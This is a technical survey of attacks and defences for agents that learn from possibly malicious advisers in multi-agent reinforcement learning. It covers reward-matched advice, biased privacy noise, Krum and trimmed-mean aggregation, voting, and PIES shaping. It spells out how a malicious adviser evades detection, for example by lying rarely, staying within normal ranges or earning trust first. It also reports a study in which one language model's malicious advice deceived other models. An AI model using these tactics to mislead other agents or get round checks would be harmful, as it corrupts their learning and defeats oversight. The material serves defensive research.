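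Scoring advisers by immediate reward can also make an honest adviser look worse than a malicious one. In the earlier payoff-delay example, the choice at the start has a reward of 0, and the next step has a reward of 10 on the good branch or 1 on the bad one. Suppose two advisers alternate between advising at the start and advising at the next step, where only one action is available. When the malicious adviser starts, it recommends the bad branch and receives a score of 0, while the honest adviser receives 1. When the honest adviser starts, it recommends the good branch and receives 0, while the malicious adviser receives 10. The malicious adviser therefore averages 5, and the honest adviser averages 0.5.

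The malicious adviser still looks better when the learner counts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the honest adviser's recommendations lead to discounted returns of 9 and 1, an average of 5, while the malicious adviser's lead to 0.9 and 10, an average of 5.45. The malicious adviser scores higher because it gave half its advice in a valuable state that the learner had reached by following the honest adviser. To correct this, the learner has to compare the advisers in the same state. In the starting state, the honest adviser's return is 9 and the malicious adviser's is 0.9.

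Another selection rule in Shen's thesis uses Q-values instead of rewards. A learner asks the neighbour whose Q-values differ most from its own, provided that the difference exceeds a threshold, on the theory that a large difference is a sign of greater experience. Shen designed this rule to let agents with slightly different sets of actions advise one another, but a malicious agent could easily exploit it. Suppose a learner values two actions at 3 and 5, and an expert values them at 4 and 8. The sum of the squared differences is 10. If a malicious neighbour claims values of 20 and 0, the sum is 314, so the learner asks that neighbour instead of the expert.

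Reward-matched advice would do no damage in Shen's own test problem, where agents assign computing tasks to cloud servers. Choosing a server there has no later consequences, so each choice's Q-value converges to its immediate reward, and two choices with the same reward are equally good.

### Hiding inside privacy noise

Noise added for privacy can also protect an attacker. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023) studies agents that share their Q-values as advice and add Laplace noise to keep them private. The learner averages the noisy values and mixes the result with its own estimates, giving the advice a weight of 10%.

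Without noise, the learner could raise an alarm whenever a value is too far from a historical norm. Noise added for privacy would make many honest values trigger that alarm, so the learner has to raise its threshold, and stronger privacy requires a higher one. If the threshold rises from 2 to 10, a malicious adviser can also shift its values by up to 10 without triggering the alarm.

In Hossain and La's attack, the malicious adviser replaces the noise an honest adviser would add with noise whose average isn't zero. It starts with a small bias and increases it until the value it sends for the learner's highest-valued action falls below the learner's own estimate, or until the bias reaches a preset limit. The adviser keeps every value within the range of possible rewards. It needs to know the privacy budget, the noise distribution and the learner's current Q-values.

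They tested the attack on grids where a team of agents hunts a target, with 10 repetitions and a privacy budget of 1. On a 10-by-10 grid with ten agents, the results were:

| Malicious agents | Average steps to the goal | Episodes to reach the best reward | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

Two malicious agents out of ten increased the number of steps by about 51%, and four increased it by only 64%. This is a lot of damage for advice with a weight of 10%, but the learner applies that weight each time it receives advice, so the bias can build up.

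The experiments are less convincing about whether the attack stays hidden. To test whether a detector would notice it, Hossain and La added noise to 100 random numbers. The attack raised the overall error but left the number of outliers unchanged. In the hunting task, rewards ranged from −1.5 to 10, but the listed detection thresholds were 100 without privacy noise and 100,000 with it. A detector with those settings would have accepted any value in the attacker's range, with or without the noise.

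Hossain and La did not test the attack on learners that select advisers by noisy rewards. These learners add the noise themselves, so a malicious adviser can't replace it with a biased version, but the adviser can still benefit from the uncertainty. In the earlier example with ε_p = 1, the noise on each score has a standard deviation of about 14, which is more than the range of the scores, so a real shortfall of 6 points is hard to see.

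### How long a fair test takes

A sound score for an adviser has to measure the return over a window longer than the delay before the harm from bad advice appears, but longer windows add noise. If each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total reward has a standard deviation of 5 over 25 steps and 10 over 100 steps. The window also includes the effects of other recommendations, so the learner may have to follow one adviser for the whole period to know whom to credit.

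As an illustration, suppose that following an honest adviser earns an average return 2 points higher than following a malicious one, and that returns have a standard deviation of 5. The standard formula for comparing two averages, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of episodes needed with each adviser:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{2^2} \approx 98$$

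With five advisers, the total is 490 episodes. If the longer window doubles the standard deviation to 10, the number per adviser rises from 98 to 392. These figures cover one comparison from one starting state. A learner that keeps a separate score for each state needs enough visits to each one.

A bad adviser can do damage much faster. In the two-action example, two recommendations were enough to give the learner the wrong preference. A learner that shifts its requests toward the better adviser as evidence accumulates would lose less than one that tests both equally, but it still has to follow some bad advice before it can tell that the advice is bad.

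The malicious adviser can make the test harder by lying less often. If it lies in half of the episodes, the gap in average returns shrinks to 1 point and the test takes 392 episodes. If it lies in one episode out of ten, the gap is 0.2 points and the test takes 9,800 episodes. The total loss over the test period also grows, from 196 points when the adviser always lies to 392 when it lies half the time and 1,960 when it lies a tenth of the time. Torrey and Taylor's learners trained for only 1,000 games, so a learner with that much training would probably finish before it caught an adviser that lies in one episode out of ten.

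*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) analyses an adviser of this mixed kind, which supplies a genuine outcome of the best action with some fixed probability and otherwise an outcome chosen to mislead. A learner that trusts the adviser completely treats both kinds of outcome as equally reliable when it updates its beliefs. The paper proposes including an estimate of how far to trust the adviser in the learner's updates.

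### Scoring advisers by long-run value

Some methods already score advisers by long-run results. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) introduced two algorithms for learning from advisers that may be far from optimal. ADMIRAL-DM uses an adviser's recommendations during learning. ADMIRAL-AE can be run beforehand to evaluate the adviser and help decide how much the learner should rely on it.

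The motivating examples are sources that are imperfect but not malicious, such as physics models that predict how a wildfire will spread. Evaluating advisers in advance suits these sources because their behaviour doesn't change afterwards, but a malicious adviser could give good advice during the evaluation and bad advice later.

Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep evaluating advisers throughout the advised period. Each learner has one table for the values of actions and another for the values of advisers. Leaving out the other agents' actions, which the full version also records, the score *H(s,d)* of adviser *d* in state *s* changes after each recommendation that the learner follows:

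$$H(s,d) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s,d) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma H(s',d)\bigr)$$

This is an estimate of the return from following adviser *d* from state *s* onward. It meets both requirements because it includes later rewards and allows advisers to be compared in the same state.

The two-action example shows how it would expose reward-matched advice. Suppose all scores are initially 0, α is 0.5, and the learner follows each adviser for two whole episodes. The first episode with each adviser leaves that adviser's score in the start state at 0, because the immediate reward is 0 and the next state has no value yet. But it raises the malicious adviser's score in the next state to 0.5, and the honest adviser's to 5. After the second episode, their scores in the start state are 0.225 and 2.25. Two episodes with each adviser are enough because nothing in this example is random. With noisy returns,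 the learner would need the sample sizes given above.

An earlier method, two-level Q-learning, gives an adviser whatever value the learner assigns to the recommended action. Subramanian and colleagues object that this judges advisers by the learner's own policy, which is poor at first. The method would also help a successful attack persist, because a learner that already prefers the bad action would rate the malicious adviser above the honest one.

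The 2023 method gives more weight to the number of advisers supporting an action before their scores are reliable. The vote for an action is the highest score among the advisers recommending it, plus the sum of the other supporters' scores divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose three malicious advisers with scores of 2 oppose an honest one with a score of 5. On the first visit, the malicious advisers win 6 to 5. On the second, they lose 4 to 5 if the scores haven't changed. A group of malicious advisers therefore has the most influence early in training.

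Subramanian and colleagues tested this method in three environments and report that it outperformed the baselines and learned to ignore bad advice. They prove that the learning algorithm converges to an equilibrium if, among other assumptions, the advisers are fixed and communication is unrestricted. The first assumption fails if a hostile adviser changes its behaviour in response to its score, and the second fails if the advice budget is tight.

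Both this paper and the ADMIRAL paper present their methods as robust to sub-optimal advisers. This is weaker than robustness to malice, because a malicious adviser can choose the states where its bad advice will be hardest to notice, instead of making mistakes only where its knowledge runs out.

### When a score locks in one adviser

Even a score that covers whole episodes can lead to strange choices of adviser. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, gave learners five advisers in a 10-by-10 grid. All five had trained to reach the same corner, but with different rewards. The "high reward" adviser received 100 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, while the "conservative" one received 5 and −0.05. Each learner asked the adviser with the largest cumulative reward so far.

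The researchers varied the chance that an adviser was available and its accuracy (the chance that it gave correct advice), each from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. Inaccurate advice was the action with the lowest Q-value, the worst the adviser could give. They ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times.

Learners chose the conservative adviser 93.16% of the time and the high-reward adviser 1.49% of the time. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to early failures. When a learner rarely reaches the goal, an adviser with a small step penalty builds up a better total reward.

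Their own reward settings contradict this explanation. One of the three intermediate advisers had a goal reward of 10 and a step penalty of only −0.01, both better than the conservative adviser's. It would earn about 10 on a successful 20-step route, compared with about 4 for the conservative adviser, and would lose less on a failed one. Yet the three intermediate advisers together received only 5.35% of the requests.

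The selection rule is a likelier explanation, because it adds up an adviser's rewards without dividing by the number of times the learner has used it. The first adviser to build a positive total stays ahead of untested advisers, whose totals are zero, and each further success extends its lead. Which adviser does this first might depend on how ties are broken or on how each one trained, since they also had different starting positions and exploration rates.

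A malicious adviser could exploit such a rule by earning trust first. Suppose its good advice gains 4 points per episode for 100 episodes, and its bad advice then loses 5 points per episode. Its total falls from 400 to zero only after 80 bad episodes. A score that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result would fall from 4 to below zero after six bad episodes.

Mesto and Cruz did not test a malicious adviser of this kind. They appear to have applied each accuracy setting to all five advisers, so the learner never had to choose between a reliable adviser and a harmful one.

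Another experiment in the same paper varied how often advisers were available and how often they were right. The goal moved every 10 episodes, and the learner always asked the adviser that specialised in the current goal. Learners succeeded in 18.1% of episodes without advice, 85.0% with advisers that were always available and always right, and 52.3% with both settings at 0.6. With both at 0.2, the success rate was 18.1%, the same as without advice. Mesto and Cruz place the threshold for useful advice at about 0.6 on both measures.

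Nearly every move in this task earned −0.1, so the experiment is close to an accidental test of reward-matched advice, like Zhan and colleagues' test with "worst teachers". However, learners without advice already failed most of the time, so bad advice could do little further harm. The learner also chose advisers by their speciality, which gave it no way to avoid those that were often wrong.

### Using a liar's advice in reverse

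A learner may be able to use advice from a consistently malicious adviser by reversing it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method for learning from several experts, who state which of two behaviours they prefer. The method estimates a trust value for each expert and reverses the preferences of any expert whose value is negative.

One test used three reliable experts and one adversary, with 200 random seeds. The adversary was either weaker than a perfect liar or lied only 25% or 50% of the time. A stabilised version of the method found the correct answer on every seed, while the standard version did so on about 16–39%. The method reversed the advice of consistent liars in proportion to their strength. It gave occasional liars little weight because their answers were less informative, whether followed or reversed.

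Reversal works best when there are two options, because rejecting one selects the other. If a learner has four possible moves, rejecting a bad recommendation still leaves three to choose from. The learner would also first have to detect that a reward-matched adviser's recommendations are bad, which it could not do using a score based on immediate rewards.

### Language models that receive malicious advice

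Language-model agents show a similar gap between judging advice and acting on it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing a good deal among online scams, and selecting a safe code change. The models were not being trained, so the study measures immediate deception rather than poisoned learning. Malicious advice from another model lowered their success rate from about 71% by an average of 40.6 percentage points, even though they could usually tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers then built a system that rates each recommendation separately, without showing the rater the adviser's argument, and uses the ratings to update its trust in the adviser. It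 raised success by 36.4 points when the adviser was malicious but reduced it by 17.2 points when the adviser was helpful. Unlike the scores above, these ratings need no reward from the environment, so a learner could in principle reject a recommendation before trying it. But the rater must be able to predict delayed harm, which a reinforcement learner starting from scratch cannot yet do.

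## Defences that combine advice from several agents

A learner can also ask several agents and merge their replies, which requires no record of past advice. Researchers have taken the aggregation rules for this from distributed machine learning, where many computers, called workers, each calculate a gradient, the direction in which a model's parameters should change, and a central server merges the results. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning that they can send anything, by accident or by design. Lei tested the value-advice attack against two of these rules, Krum and the trimmed mean.

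### Three rules on one set of replies

Suppose five agents send a learner their Q-values for two actions, left and right, and one of them is malicious.

| Agent | Left | Right | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Malicious | 20 | 0 | 519 |

The honest agents' replies average 5 for left and 7 for right, so the learner should prefer right. The mean of all five replies is 8 for left and 5.6 for right, so a learner that uses it would prefer left.

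Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this weakness affects every weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights. A single attacker can force any result by subtracting the other agents' contributions from its target and dividing by its own weight. To make the mean above come out at 10 and 0, the malicious agent would send 30 and −28. It would need to know the other agents' replies to hit those values exactly, but it could reverse the preference without knowing them if its lie were large enough.

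Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed as a remedy, selects one agent's reply and ignores the rest. With *n* agents, of which up to *f* may be malicious, each reply *V_i* gets a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here *N(i)* contains the *n* − *f* − 2 other replies closest to *V_i*. The learner adopts the reply with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the agent with the lowest identifying number. With five agents and one attacker, each reply's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. Agent B's nearest neighbours are C and D, each at a squared distance of 1, so B scores 2 and the learner adopts its values of 5 and 7.

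Scoring each reply only by its distance to the nearest other replies prevents a form of collusion. If the score included distances to all the other replies, one malicious agent could send an extreme reply that moved the centre of the set away from the honest agents, and a second could send a reply at that centre and have it selected.

The trimmed mean treats each action separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it as the average of the values that remain after discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest. Dropping one value at each end removes 4 and 20 for left, leaving an average of 5.33. For right, it removes 0 and 8, leaving an average of 6.67, so the learner again prefers right.

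### Lies within the normal range

Both rules work well here because the false values are very far from the honest ones. Lei's malicious peer makes a smaller change, adding at most twice the usual spread to its honest values. The honest spread in the example is about 0.7 for each action, so a peer whose honest values were 5 and 7 would send at most 6.4 and 8.4.

Krum still selects B. The mean for right rises from 7 to 7.28, but the trimmed mean rises to 7.33, because it drops the false 8.4 and the honest 6 but keeps the honest 8. The trimmed mean usually does a little better than in this example. If four agents make independent, normally distributed errors, a lie of two standard deviations by one of them shifts the plain mean by 0.5 standard deviations, and larger lies shift it further. The trimmed mean shifts by at most 0.42 standard deviations however large the lie, so it protects a learner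 from large lies but does little about small ones.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives a general limit on the trimmed mean's error when the learner knows the number of attackers, *b*:

$$\text{squared error} \le \frac{2b(n-b)}{(n-2b)^2}\,\zeta^2$$

ζ measures how far honest replies differ from their average. With one attacker, the error can reach 1.22ζ among four agents, 0.94ζ among five and 0.53ζ among ten. Adding honest agents lowers this limit, but it doubles if the honest agents disagree twice as much.

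### What the guarantees assume

Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* is the number of attackers and *n* is the total number of agents, so guarding against one attacker needs at least five agents. For the trimmed mean, the share of values discarded at each end must be at least the attackers' share of the group and less than half, so one attacker among four agents is acceptable. Both methods require choosing in advance how many attackers to guard against. Setting this number too low lets attackers' advice through, and setting it too high discards honest information.

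Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest replies are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient *g*, and that their noise is small:

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\eta}, \qquad \eta^2 = 2h + \frac{2f\,\bigl[\,h-2+f(h-1)\,\bigr]}{h-f-2}$$

Here *h* = *n* − *f* is the number of honest agents. The product √*d* σ is the typical distance between an honest reply and the truth, where *d* is the number of values in each reply. For five agents and one attacker, η is 4.24, so this distance must stay below about 24% of the gradient's length. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the same noise condition for Krum. Adding privacy noise to the advice increases σ, which makes the condition harder to meet.

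When the conditions hold, Krum's average output lies within η√*d* σ of the true gradient and points in roughly the right direction. Training proceeds until the gradient is small compared with the noise, and malicious workers can then exploit the noise to bias the result.

This guarantee is less useful for Q-values, because adding 100 to every Q-value makes the vector much longer, and the condition easier to satisfy, without changing the gaps between actions. In the example, the honest noise is 1 and the vector (5, 7) has a length of 8.6, so the condition holds. But the guarantee still allows an error of 4.24, so the average output could be as far away as (8, 4), which reverses the preference. That is a worst case, and Krum did far better in the example, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a learner will choose the right action.

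Krum also gives up much of the benefit of pooling, since it keeps only one of the *n* replies. The variant MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring replies. In the example, averaging the best three gives 5.33 and 7.33. Blanchard and colleagues left MultiKrum's robustness unproven. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with error bounds never worse than Krum's and better in realistic cases. Lei tested only the original Krum.

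### The value-advice attack under Krum and trimmed mean

Lei ran the attack under both rules in the same six settings as the undefended tests. The figures show extra steps for cleaning and routing, and lost reward for traffic control, both relative to what the thesis calls the "normal situation".

| Task | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, small | 57.40% | 154.33% | 197.75% |
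| Cleaning, large | 58.76% | 108.92% | 52.86% |
| Routing, small | 148.59% | 142.78% | 88.43% |
| Routing, large | 91.16% | 73.50% | 86.80% |
| Traffic, small | 22.19% | 17.72% | 18.53% |
| Traffic, large | 24.12% | 8.01% | 10.29% |

Lei concludes that the attack did more damage with these defences than without them, because the rules sometimes discarded advice from honest agents. In the table, the damage was greater with a defence in only three of the twelve comparisons, all in the cleaning task. It was smaller in the other nine, although often not by much. In small routing, for example, Krum reduced the increase in steps only from 148.59% to 142.78%. A fairer conclusion is that neither rule stopped the attack and both were unreliable.

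Even the three exceptions are hard to interpret, because Lei never states which aggregation rule the attack-free learners used. If they used the plain mean, the figures for the defended learners combine the harm from the attack with any harm from the rule itself. For example, the cleaning team might need 100 steps with the plain mean and no attack, 200 with Krum and no attack, and 254 with Krum under attack. The increase from 100 to 254 matches the reported 154%, but the attack would account for only the increase from 200 to 254, which is 27%.

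If the attack-free learners instead used the same rule as the attacked ones, each column has its own baseline. The percentages then measure the attack's effect correctly, but a larger percentage does not necessarily mean more steps. Testing each rule with and without the attack, and reporting the results in steps, would show both the attack's effect on each rule and which rule takes more steps under attack.

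Krum could plausibly worsen results by itself, because it keeps only one estimate. The trimmed mean is less likely to do so. With four agents and one value dropped at each end, it averages the middle two. If the agents' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, this average has a standard error of about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the plain mean. Such a small loss of precision can hardly explain an increase of 197.75%. The same rule and attack produced an increase of only 52.86% in the large version of the task, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

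The main cleaning and routing experiments also failed to meet Krum's requirement that the number of agents exceed 2*f* + 2, since they used four agents, one of them malicious. With four agents, Krum would score each reply only by its squared distance to the nearest other reply, so a malicious agent could have its reply chosen by placing it close to an outlier. Suppose the honest replies are those of A, B and C in the example, and the malicious agent sends 5 and 8.9. Its squared distance from C is 0.81, smaller than that between any two honest replies. C and the malicious agent tie for the lowest score, and the learner values the action right at either 8 or 8.9, while the honest average is 7.

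However, Lei describes Krum as comparing each reply with its *n* − *f* nearest neighbours rather than *n* − *f* − 2, which with four agents means all three others. Blanchard and colleagues say that a rule based on all the distances can tolerate one attacker but not two. Such a rule would select B in the four-agent example. If Lei's program followed the description, the lack of a fifth agent may have mattered less.

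The large traffic test had six intersections. If one agent controlled each, this was the only one of the six settings that met Krum's condition. Krum helped most there, cutting the loss by two thirds. The trimmed mean also had its best result there, although its condition held in every setting, so the larger group may explain both results. A larger group does not help if the number of attackers grows in proportion. Among ten agents, Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers and the trimmed mean's covers at most four.

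### When honest agents disagree

*Cronus* (2019), a paper on collaborative learning, points out that Krum relies on honest replies being close together. This is reasonable in distributed training, where workers evaluate the same model on samples of similar data. Reinforcement learning agents, however, start with different random network parameters and visit different states. An agent that has never entered a corridor may still have its initial estimate of the corridor's value, while another has already found the reward at the end.

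Suppose three honest novices rate the actions left and right as (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). A fourth honest agent has discovered that right leads to a large payoff and rates them (2, 9). A malicious agent has also discovered this, but replies (2.5, 2.5). Under Krum, the malicious reply scores 1, each novice's reply scores 1.5 and the experienced agent's reply scores 78.5. The learner adopts the malicious reply because it has the lowest score, and does not learn about the payoff.

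The trimmed mean discards the 9 and values right at 2.5. Even the plain mean does better, valuing right at 3.7 and still ranking it above left. The malicious agent did not have to exaggerate anything, because values in the middle of the novices' uninformed estimates were the least likely to be discarded. This is the kind of loss Lei meant in suggesting that the rules cancel good advice, and it is most likely early in training or in tasks with rare rewards.

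Disagreement among honest agents helps an attacker because it widens the range within which false advice looks normal and makes a well-informed agent look like an outlier. An aggregation rule that uses only the reported Q-values cannot tell whether an outlier is well informed or malicious. A learner could give more weight to agents that have visited the state more often, but a malicious agent could inflate its visit count as easily as its Q-values.

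### Learning the weights

An alternative is to learn how much each adviser's reply should count. Chapter 3 of Lei's thesis does this with a graph neural network, whose connections follow which agents can communicate. A version appeared in a journal as *A GNN-based teacher–student framework with multi-advice* (2024). All the agents learn at the same time, and none is an expert.

When learner *i* asks for help, each neighbour *j* replies with its Q-values for all the actions, *A_ij*. The first layer of the network combines them:

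$$A_i^{(1)} = f\Bigl(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,A_{ij} + b\Bigr)$$

The weights α_ij and the constant *b* are trainable, and *f* is either a linear or an activation function. A second layer combines the neighbours' first-layer results, so advice, including a malicious agent's, can reach the learner from two links away. The learner takes the action with the highest combined value, receives a reward and updates its Q-values. It then trains the network to reduce the squared difference between the combined advice and its updated Q-values.

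With six agents in the cleaning task, this method needed 25–59% fewer steps than two-level Q-learning, depending on grid size. It needed 28–59% fewer than a method that weights each adviser by the square root of the number of times it has visited the state. The grid learners asked for advice only during the first four episodes.

Lei also tested the method with a malicious agent and reported no significant difference in reward. The text does not describe what the agent sent, give figures or report testing the comparison methods against the same attack. The result is encouraging, but the attack may simply have been weak. In another test, where communication failures made much of the advice effectively random, Lei found that the method improved little on the alternatives.

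Trainable weights help against a peer that always adds the same error. If a peer with a weight of 0.25 always adds 2 to its values, a constant *b* of −0.5 cancels the effect exactly. But the weights stay fixed between updates, so Blanchard and colleagues' argument about weighted sums still applies to each reply if *f* is linear. A peer that gained the same weight by giving honest advice could suddenly add 40 to one action's value, raising the combined estimate by 10 before training could adjust the weights.

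The training target is a more serious problem when reward-matched advice has already misled the learner. In the earlier two-branch example, the good action is worth 9 and the bad one 0.9, but a misled learner has tried only the bad action and values them at 0 and 0.9. Measured against the learner's own table, an honest adviser that sends 9 and 0.9 has a squared error of 81, while a malicious adviser that sends 0 and 0.9 has an error of zero. If the training covers every action, it will favour the malicious adviser until the learner tries the good branch.

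### Several imperfect advisers

Zhan and colleagues give the most developed theory of learning from several advisers that may be bad at the task. The first time their learner reaches a state, it asks all the advisers for an action and stores the majority's choice as the recommendation of a "grand teacher". Each adviser therefore needs a budget of only one recommendation per state. In each round *i* of training, the learner follows the grand teacher for a share β_i of its behaviour and its own algorithm, REGAL.C, for the rest.

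They bound the learner's regret, the reward it gives up compared with the best policy, over *T* steps:

$$\Delta(T) = \mathcal{O}\left((1-\beta+\rho\beta)\,H\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log\frac{|A|T}{\delta}}\right)$$

|*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *H* limits how much better one starting state can be than another. The first factor expresses the effect of advice, where ρ is the grand teacher's regret divided by REGAL.C's. With β = 0.5, a perfect grand teacher (ρ = 0) halves the bound, and one with three times REGAL.C's regret doubles it.

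Zhan and colleagues summarise this as good teachers helping and bad teachers hurting. However, the theorem understates the harm from bad teachers because it sets β to the smallest share of control in any round. This is cautious when advice helps, but a safe bound for harmful advice has to use the largest share. In their experiments, the share fell from 0.5 to about 0.001. For ρ = 3, the smallest share multiplies the usual regret by only 1.002, although the first round alone would incur twice the usual regret.

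ρ also grows over time if an adviser is persistently bad. If following the advice loses a fixed amount of reward per step, the adviser's regret grows in proportion to *T*, while the bound for REGAL.C grows roughly with the square root of *T*. ρ would therefore grow about tenfold over 100 times as many steps. The learner avoids this only because it stops relying on the advice.

The theory assumes a known value for *H* and a finite task that does not change, but the task does change when several agents learn together. It also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good. This rules out permanent traps, which a malicious adviser would want to use.

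In each condition, all ten advisers were of the same type (optimal, random or "worst"), so the experiments do not test whether voting can limit the influence of a malicious minority. The "worst" group had no honest advisers to outvote the bad ones, and the learner recovered because its own algorithm took over.

### Voting on single actions

When the learner takes a vote, each adviser counts once, so a malicious agent cannot gain influence by exaggerating its preference, as it can when the learner averages Q-values. Its recommendation also gets no extra weight for matching the immediate reward. If most advisers know where each action leads, they can outvote the malicious agent before the learner takes the bad action, whereas scoring advisers by past results requires the learner to follow some bad advice first.

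The difficulty is that advisers must know an action's later consequences. Suppose a learner asks five advisers to choose between two actions. Malicious advisers always name the bad action, and each honest adviser independently names the good action with the probability shown at the top of the column. The table shows how often the majority names the good action.

| Malicious advisers | Honest advisers 90% accurate | 70% accurate | 50% accurate |
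|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 84% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 65% | 31% |
| 2 | 73% | 34% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Well-trained advisers can outvote one malicious adviser. But advisers that are still learning may be right only about half the time in the states that a reward-matched attack would target, because an agent cannot distinguish two actions with the same immediate reward until it has learned what follows each one. A single malicious vote then makes the majority correct less than half the time.

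Honest advisers' mistakes may not be independent. In a group of peers that advise one another, an agent that has followed bad advice may come to prefer the bad action and recommend it in good faith. If a malicious agent misleads two other members of a group of five in this way, a majority of three recommends the bad action, even though two of the three are honest.

A vote also ignores how much a choice matters. An adviser that has learned that the good action is worth 8.1 more counts no more than one that is guessing. Letting uncertain advisers abstain, as da Silva and colleagues do, gives informed advisers more influence, but a malicious agent has no reason to abstain. In a state that few agents have learned about, it may be the only one to reply, and its single vote is then the majority. A learner could ignore advice unless at least three agents replied, but it would then go without help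 in the unfamiliar states where it needs help most.

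## Defences that limit how long advice can steer the learner

Scoring advisers and combining their replies both require some way to tell good advice from bad. A learner doesn't need one if it limits what advice can affect and for how long. It lets advice influence its actions, but updates its Q-values using only rewards from the environment, and it reduces the influence of advice to zero during training. Bad advice can then slow learning, but a learner that keeps exploring will eventually correct its estimates.

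### Policy invariant explicit shaping

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method of this kind called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). "Policy invariant" means advice does not change which policy is best for the learner. The adviser gives each action a numerical bonus instead of recommending a single action. A recommendation is easy to convert into this form, for example by giving the recommended action a bonus of 1 and the others 0.

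The learner keeps two tables, one for its Q-values and one for Φ(*s,a*), the value of the advice:

1. The learner takes action *a* in state *s*. It receives the true reward *r* and the adviser's bonus *r*_adv, arrives in state *s′*, and picks its next action *a′*.
2. It updates its Q-value from the true reward alone, using Sarsa:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

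3. It updates the value of the advice from the bonus alone:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\Phi(s,a) + \beta\,\bigl(r_{\text{adv}} + \gamma \Phi(s',a')\bigr)$$

4. Except when exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest combined score, *Q(s,a)* + ξΦ(*s,a*).
5. After each episode, it lowers the weight ξ by 1/*C*. The weight is 1 in the first episode and reaches 0 after *C* episodes.

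(The paper gives Φ the opposite sign and subtracts it, which has the same effect.)

Φ includes later bonuses as well as the current one, so an adviser can use it to promote a whole route. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on every step can build up to a value of 10.

Suppose a learner's estimates are 9 for the good action in the earlier two-branch example and 0.9 for the bad one, and an adviser has raised Φ for the bad action to 10. With *C* = 10, the bad action's combined score is 10.9 in the first episode, 9.9 in the second and 8.9 in the third. The third score is below 9, so the learner returns to the good action. If the adviser had raised Φ to 100, the learner would have chosen the bad action in all ten episodes. PIES accepts bonuses of any size, so a cautious learner should cap them.

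Fading out the weight on advice reduces its influence gradually only in states the learner already knows something about. Where every Q-value is still 0, a weight of 0.1 ranks the advised action first, just as a weight of 1 does. A malicious adviser therefore keeps almost full control over the learner's actions in unfamiliar states until the fade ends.

### What the guarantee covers

After *C* episodes the combined score equals the Q-value, so the learner is an ordinary Sarsa learner whose table starts from unusual values. The convergence theorem of Singh and colleagues holds for any starting values. The learner therefore converges to the best policy, however bad the advice was, if it meets the conditions given earlier, which include visiting every state-action pair infinitely often and gradually becoming greedy.

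A learner that followed its adviser completely for *C* episodes and then ignored it would also converge, so the guarantee does not depend on the gradual fade. The fade does affect the loss before convergence, because an informed learner can stop following the advice before its weight reaches zero.

Keeping Φ in its own table does not fully isolate the Q-values either. While ξ is above zero, Sarsa can give a low Q-value to a good action that is followed by bad advice, as in the earlier two-door example. Using Q-learning with the same fade would avoid this.

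The method also does not correct a false preference that the learner has already formed. If the learner has learned from advice to prefer the bad branch, it still has to try the good one at random, as it would without this defence. Unlike a learner that always obeys advice, a PIES learner also explores while it is receiving advice, so it can start trying the good branch before the fade ends.

### The flaw in potential-based advice

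Behboudian and colleagues designed PIES after finding an error in an older method that added advice to the learner's reward. Adding rewards to speed up learning, called reward shaping, can easily backfire. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in circles because circling let it collect the extra reward repeatedly.

Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer gives each state a number *P(s)*, its potential, and pays the learner for the change in potential on each move:

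$$F = \gamma P(s') - P(s)$$

Suppose the learner moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5 and back, with γ = 0.9. The shaping rewards for the two moves are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2, so the discounted total for the round trip is 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38. Over a long run, the intermediate potentials cancel and every policy gets the same total shaping reward from the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

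*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that, for a learner with a table of Q-values and epsilon-greedy exploration, fixed potentials have the same effect as starting the Q-values in each state at *P(s)*. A malicious adviser that set the potentials could therefore do as much harm as badly chosen starting values, which could delay the learner but not change which policy is best.

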